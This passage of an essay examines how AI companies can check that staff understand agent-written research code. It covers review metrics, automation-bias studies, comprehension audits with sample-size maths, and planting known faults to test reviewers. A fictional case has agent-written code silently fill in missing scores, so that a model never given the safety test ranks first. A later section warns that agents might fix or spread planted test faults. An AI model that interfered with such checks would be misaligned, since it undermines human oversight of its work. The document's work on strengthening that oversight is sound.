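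Experts also review faster. The engineer who designed the data loader might need five minutes for a change that would take a newcomer an hour, so it is fairer to compare each reviewer with their own past reviews of similar work. Even an expert, though, can't read 7,000 new lines in two minutes. It is also fairer to compare reviewers' comments with their own earlier ones. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of how reviewers' comments on agents' code change with experience, found that some people focus on naming and others on tests or documentation, and that no single fixed measure worked for everyone. Measuring how far each person's comments had moved from their earlier ones worked better.

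Finally, better code needs fewer comments. If an agent's changes contained six faults each in January and three in December, and a reviewer caught half of them both times, her comments would fall by 50% although she was just as careful. Automatic formatting tools also reduce comments by removing small errors that people used to point out. A second person can help distinguish better code from weaker review by examining a random sample of the approved changes in depth. If they find very little, the lack of comments was probably justified, though planting known faults tests the reviewer more directly.

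The review depth should be 0 if the reviewer plainly did not have time to read the work, unless other evidence shows that they read it elsewhere. Because time and comments can be false signals, a long review should not raise the depth without the record that each depth requires. A comment such as "did both models train on the same data?", followed by a corrected comparison, is much better evidence than having the document open for four hours.

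## Testing whether reviewers understood what they approved

Review time and review comments can't show that a reviewer understood the work. Someone has to test that, either by asking the people responsible to explain the work without AI help or by planting known faults and counting how many they find. Both tests take skilled people's time. Part of the reason they may justify that time is that, in some experiments, people who relied on automation checked less or understood less.

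### Relying on an automated aid

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those with only the flight instruments responded much more reliably.

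Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, from commission errors, in which the person follows the aid's wrong advice. A reviewer who relies on an agent's summary can make either error, by missing a crashed run that the summary leaves out or by accepting a claimed improvement that the chart does not support.

Mosier and colleagues (1996) tested students and professional pilots in simulators and linked a sense of accountability to more checking, so making people accountable might seem to be the remedy. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also studied people who saw themselves as accountable, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*.

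But *Automation Bias*, a fuller account of the pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. The link appeared only when the researchers later compared pilots who reported feeling accountable with those who did not, and the first group may simply have been more careful people. Putting a reviewer's name on an approval also imposes accountability, so it may do little to make the reviewer check.

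### Learning and reviewing with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured how well developers understood code they had just finished. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group with the chatbot scored 17% lower.

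The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which matters here because finding errors is much of a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the chatbot. Four developers had it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it how the code worked. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Six people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison illustrates why a company can't judge understanding from merged code, since both groups could have submitted the same code.

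People using the chatbot had to write questions and move code around, while an agent can do a whole project from one request. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss of understanding. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about AI research, where people who are less involved in the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. Some 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they were still uncertain about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and experiments on what reviewers actually do are less reassuring.

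*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated and varied which sections had the label. Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex sections, but the length of their eye movements suggests they did not scan it more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

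*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions in a larger experiment, asking 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. According to Rahman and colleagues, labelling the revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This is worrying for research code because its hardest parts often determine the result.

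*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a smaller laboratory study from 2024 in which the 28 participants were poor at recognising AI-written code, but checked more and repaired it better when the researchers told them which code it was. However, they were repairing short fragments and had to work on the code to finish the task, whereas a reviewer can finish a review by pressing a button.

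Giving reviewers an AI assistant may also change what they look at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises the research as showing that AI-written reviews redirected experts' attention and helped them find additional minor problems, but no additional serious ones, and did not save time.

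None of these experiments followed researchers reviewing an agent's experiments over months, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written changes. The evidence is enough reason to doubt that approval implies understanding, but a company has to test its own reviewers to learn how often they approve work they don't understand.

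### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a contribution, much as in a thesis defence. A licensing examiner similarly tests whether someone can run a nuclear plant, but a comprehension audit tests a team's understanding of a particular piece of work it accepted.

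The auditors need an expert's technical knowledge of the field and about two weeks to learn how the company works. They then follow its projects and choose which ones to audit. They should choose some at random, so that the results represent the company as a whole. They can choose others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a drop in the number of review comments. Yu and colleagues also suggest looking for a long unbroken run of approvals by one reviewer.

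The auditors prepare without the team's knowledge. They read the specification, code, results and decision records, and plan their questions. They may use AI to help them learn the work, but they have to know it well enough to run the meeting themselves. If the evidence of understanding is already strong or the risk is low, they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why. They cannot drop an audit they selected at random, since that would bias the sample.

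The team learns of the audit only when the auditors ask for a meeting. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors can add anyone who had a material part in the work. The meeting must happen soon enough that the team can't learn what it should already have known. If it doesn't happen in time, the auditors record "Unable to Assess", and the company must treat the contribution as failed until the meeting takes place.

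At the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed. The team can use tools, including AI, to find a file or show a chart, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. The auditors repeat each answer back to check their understanding, then ask follow-up questions. Team members must say if they learned something only after the work was finished, because the audit concerns what they understood when they accepted it.

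The auditors then give one of three grades.

| Grade | What it means | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | For every important aspect, someone on the team could answer | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | Nobody could answer about some less critical part, perhaps because an expert had left | A deadline for learning it, and a follow-up meeting |
| Failure | A critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part | No release of anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem |

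A failed test pauses the team's development of the work as well as releases, including internal ones. An executive becomes responsible for the remedy. If a department fails repeatedly, the company suspends its permission to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. The consequences are deliberately severe for the organisation, but individuals should face no discipline or bad performance review for failing to answer.

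The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If it still disagrees, it can appeal to a review board, which examines the notes or recording of the meeting and can order a new audit by other people. The board should normally rely on the original meeting, since a second one would give the team more time to study. Restrictions stay in force during the appeal, which gives the company a reason to want a quick decision but could do it serious harm if the team was failed by mistake.

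### A team that misdescribed its own code

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the audit with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In the first, a team of five builds a system that tries many settings for fine-tuning a model and scores the resulting models on accuracy, on whether they still pass older tests, and on a safety filter. The system combines the scores into one and automatically sends the best model to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code over six weeks.

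The usual signs were healthy. The automated tests passed, a person reviewed every pull request, and reviews took a normal amount of time. The auditors chose the project because the amount of merged code had tripled while comments per line fell. (The paper says that every process metric was green, which overlooks the one that prompted the audit.)

The team lead describes the system fluently and gives a good reason for combining the scores. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead answers that the system leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague opens it and finds that the system keeps the run and replaces each missing score with the median of the completed runs. The lead does not know whether such a run has ever ranked first.

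With equal weights and invented scores, it is easy to see how one could:

| Run | Accuracy | Older tests | Safety | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80.0 |
| B | 78 | 88 | 90 | 85.3 |
| C | 76 | 86 | 80 | 80.7 |
| D, stopped early | 90 | 88 (filled in) | 80 (filled in) | 86.0 |

Run D comes first, so the system sends other teams a model that was never given the safety test. The team passes the audit on its knowledge of the design but fails on the implementation. It must find out whether the system has sent out an untested model, correct the code and show that it now understands the code.

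The example is a good argument for follow-up questions. A reviewer who had read only the agent's summary could have given the lead's first answer, and a fixed questionnaire would probably have missed the fault.

In the second case, an engineer runs a set of tests twice because one benchmark result swings by six points. He reports the second run, records the cause as unresolved, and admits under questioning that he can't justify excluding the first. He passes because he understands what he did and where it is weak. The audit is therefore useful for measuring understanding, but a pass does not show that the research is sound. The company still needs someone to review the result and decide whether the report should go out.

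### How many audits to run

A few audits can miss a widespread problem by chance. Suppose a share *f* of contributions would fail, and the auditors pick *n* of them at random. Each audit has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding no failure, so the probability that all *n* find none is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a chance of at least *p* of finding one or more failures, the auditors need:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≥ *p*

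Moving the terms around gives (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *f*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

The number of audits is the right-hand side, rounded up. If 10% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 90% chance of finding one, the result is ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9), or 21.9, so they need 22. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for other cases:

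| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The method is suited to catching a general loss of understanding, but it is poor at finding rare failures. If 1% of contributions would fail, auditors would need to audit 230 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one, so they would have to rely on warning signs to decide where to look.

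The formula assumes random selection and independent failures, but independence is doubtful because people on the same team share habits, deadlines and managers. Suppose a company has ten equally productive teams, and one understands none of its work while the other nine understand all of theirs. The failure rate is 10%, but if the auditors spread their 22 audits over five randomly chosen teams, they have only a 50% chance of finding a failure, because half the time they won't pick that team. Auditing every team would be certain to find one, so it is better to draw some audits from each team than to draw them all from a few.

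The calculation also assumes that an audit always detects poor understanding. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but if auditors recognise only 70% of the teams that should fail, the effective rate falls from 10% to 7%, and they need 32 audits instead of 22.

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 audits would find no failures about one time in ten. A company that passes all 22 can say that a failure rate much above 10% is unlikely, but not that its researchers understand everything they approve. It should report random audits separately from those prompted by warning signs, because contributions with warning signs will probably fail more often.

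### Planting known faults

An alternative to questioning reviewers is to give them work with a known fault and see whether they find it. In airport X-ray screening, software adds a picture of a weapon to the image of an ordinary bag, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught it. The experiment described earlier, in which most paid testers failed to block a dangerous command, used the same idea.

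Software engineers have also used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this in the early 1970s. If reviewers find 35% of the planted faults, and real faults are equally easy to find, they have probably found about 35% of the real ones too.

For AI research, the planted faults should resemble mistakes that could change a conclusion. In the training-order experiment, someone could let one model train for more steps than the other, or use the same random seed for all the "repeat" runs. In the data-filtering project, they could put test questions into the training data. Catching misspelled variable names, which would be easier to plant, would be weak evidence that a reviewer can judge an experiment.

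Suppose a company plants 20 such faults, one in each of 20 experiments, and its reviewers catch seven. The detection rate is 7 ÷ 20, or 35%. With so few trials, luck could have moved the result a long way in either direction. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% range of:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate of 0.35, *n* is 20, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.374 ± 0.193, or about 18% to 57%. The company can conclude that its reviewers probably miss a large share of such faults, but it can't tell whether they miss less than half or more than four-fifths. If they caught 35 of 100, the range would narrow to about 26% to 45%.

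The same uncertainty applies to Mills' estimate. If the reviewers also found 14 real faults, the best guess is that there were 14 ÷ 0.35, or 40, so they missed 26. Using the ends of the range gives a total of about 25 to 77. The interval also treats the 20 trials as independent, so it is too narrow if one weak reviewer handled most of them.

A high catch rate can come from suspicion instead of understanding, since a reviewer who rejected every experiment would catch all 20. The test should include experiments with no planted fault and measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong, so rejecting the training-order experiment because of its chart colours would not count as finding the unequal training.

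### Removing the faults safely

A planted fault that stays in the code could do more harm than the test prevents. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel's maintainers, without asking them first, to see whether they would notice. The researchers said they had kept the flaws out of the kernel. When the maintainers learned of the test, they suspended contributions from the university and spent weeks re-examining its earlier patches.

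The safest approach is to use a copy of a finished experiment that nobody can merge or run on shared data. This works well for measuring skill, but reviewers may recognise old work or realise that nothing depends on the answer. Planting faults in current work is more realistic and needs stricter controls:

- Someone outside the team keeps a list of every fault, with its exact location and the original code. A second person can open the list if the first is away.
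- The merge system blocks any version that contains a planted fault, even if a reviewer has approved it.
- The reviewer learns about the fault as soon as they make their decision, before anyone builds on the work.
- The company restores the saved original instead of trying to repair the altered copy, and checks that the two match exactly.
- If the reviewer missed the fault, someone else reviews the original, because it may contain real faults that the reviewer missed too.

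The company also has to keep agents away from the altered copy. An agent that found the fault might fix it and spoil the test, or copy it into other code not on the list.

Even with good controls, reviewers will learn that some faults are planted. This may be useful, because people who expect faults look harder, but it also makes the measured detection rate too high. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners search bags. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If half of a company's test experiments contain faults, its reviewers will probably catch a much larger share of them than they would in an ordinary week.

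The company should tell reviewers that it plants faults but not when, and it should plant them rarely. It should vary the faults and base them on real past mistakes, because reviewers may otherwise learn to recognise the style of whoever writes them. A reviewer who checks every experiment for unequal training, because the last three planted faults were of that kind, will score well but may miss every other kind of fault. The company should therefore treat the measured detection rate as an optimistic estimate, and a low rate is more informative than a high one.

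Planted faults show only how often reviewers notice the kinds of faults someone thought to plant, but they give a company a number it can track over time. A comprehension audit can reveal a gap nobody had thought of, as with the run that stopped early, but it takes much longer. A company could use planted faults for routine reviews and keep audits for the work that needs the deepest understanding.

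### The case against comprehension audits

A team might cram between the notice and the meeting, using an AI to explain code that its members had approved without reading. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and records from the time of the approval. They do not fix the length of the notice, and a capable researcher can learn a lot about a small project in two days. Cramming at least leaves the team understanding its work, but understanding gained afterwards can't show that the approval was informed at the time, so auditors should give more weight to dated notes than to a polished answer.

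People might also use AI during the meeting. In one early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway, and in the next about 25% did, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin found no such cheating after moving to a platform that let them record screens. The participants were paid online workers with little at stake, so the rates would probably differ at an AI company, but the rule clearly needs supervision. Auditors should hold the meeting in person or record the screens.

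A more serious worry is that audits will create scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control a "moral crumple zone". An engineer whose manager expects 20 approvals a day may fail an audit because nobody could understand that much. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the team shares responsibility, an executive owns the remedy, and the company may not punish anyone who took part. These are good rules, but four people who halt a release by failing to answer questions will find it hard to believe that nobody blames them. Auditors should also report how much time the team had for review, so that readers can tell a careless team from an overloaded one.

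Protecting individuals is in some tension with making them feel accountable. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make researchers check more, partly because of the 1996 research. If accountability helps only when people feel it, a process without personal consequences might have little effect on researchers. Such a process might also work better than a threat, since taking pride in explaining one's own work is a way of feeling accountable. Nobody has tested this, but the audit would be worth having for detection alone.

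Auditors could depend too much on the companies they examine. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and there are few leading AI companies to hire them or let them in, so an auditor that writes a harsh report could lose its access. Rotating auditors and putting them under a separate board would help. The strongest safeguard would be a legal requirement for external audits in which the company does not choose the auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, which would make audits practical, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work.

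The audits would take a moderate amount of work for a large company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, not counting the company's work on access and training. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months. Most of the staff time would be spent in meetings, since 22 meetings of 90 minutes with four people each come to 132 hours. Finding the auditors is likely to be harder than paying them, because AI companies want to hire the same people. Frequent audit failures would add delays, though they would also give the company a good reason to slow down.

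The weakest point is that nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. The grading rules are new, and two auditors might disagree about whether a gap in understanding is critical. In the proposed pilot, auditors would grade separately to see how often they agree, with a target of 90%. The pilot would also test whether they can prepare and schedule audits on time. It would not block any releases.

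Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot could find no gaps either because the staff understand their work or because the audit can't detect when they don't. Mock audits could help distinguish the two. A company could ask volunteers from another team to spend an hour with an agent's summary and then answer questions as if the project were theirs. It wouldn't tell the auditors which groups were real. If the volunteers passed as often as the real teams, the company would know, before any release depended on the result, that the audit was not measuring understanding.
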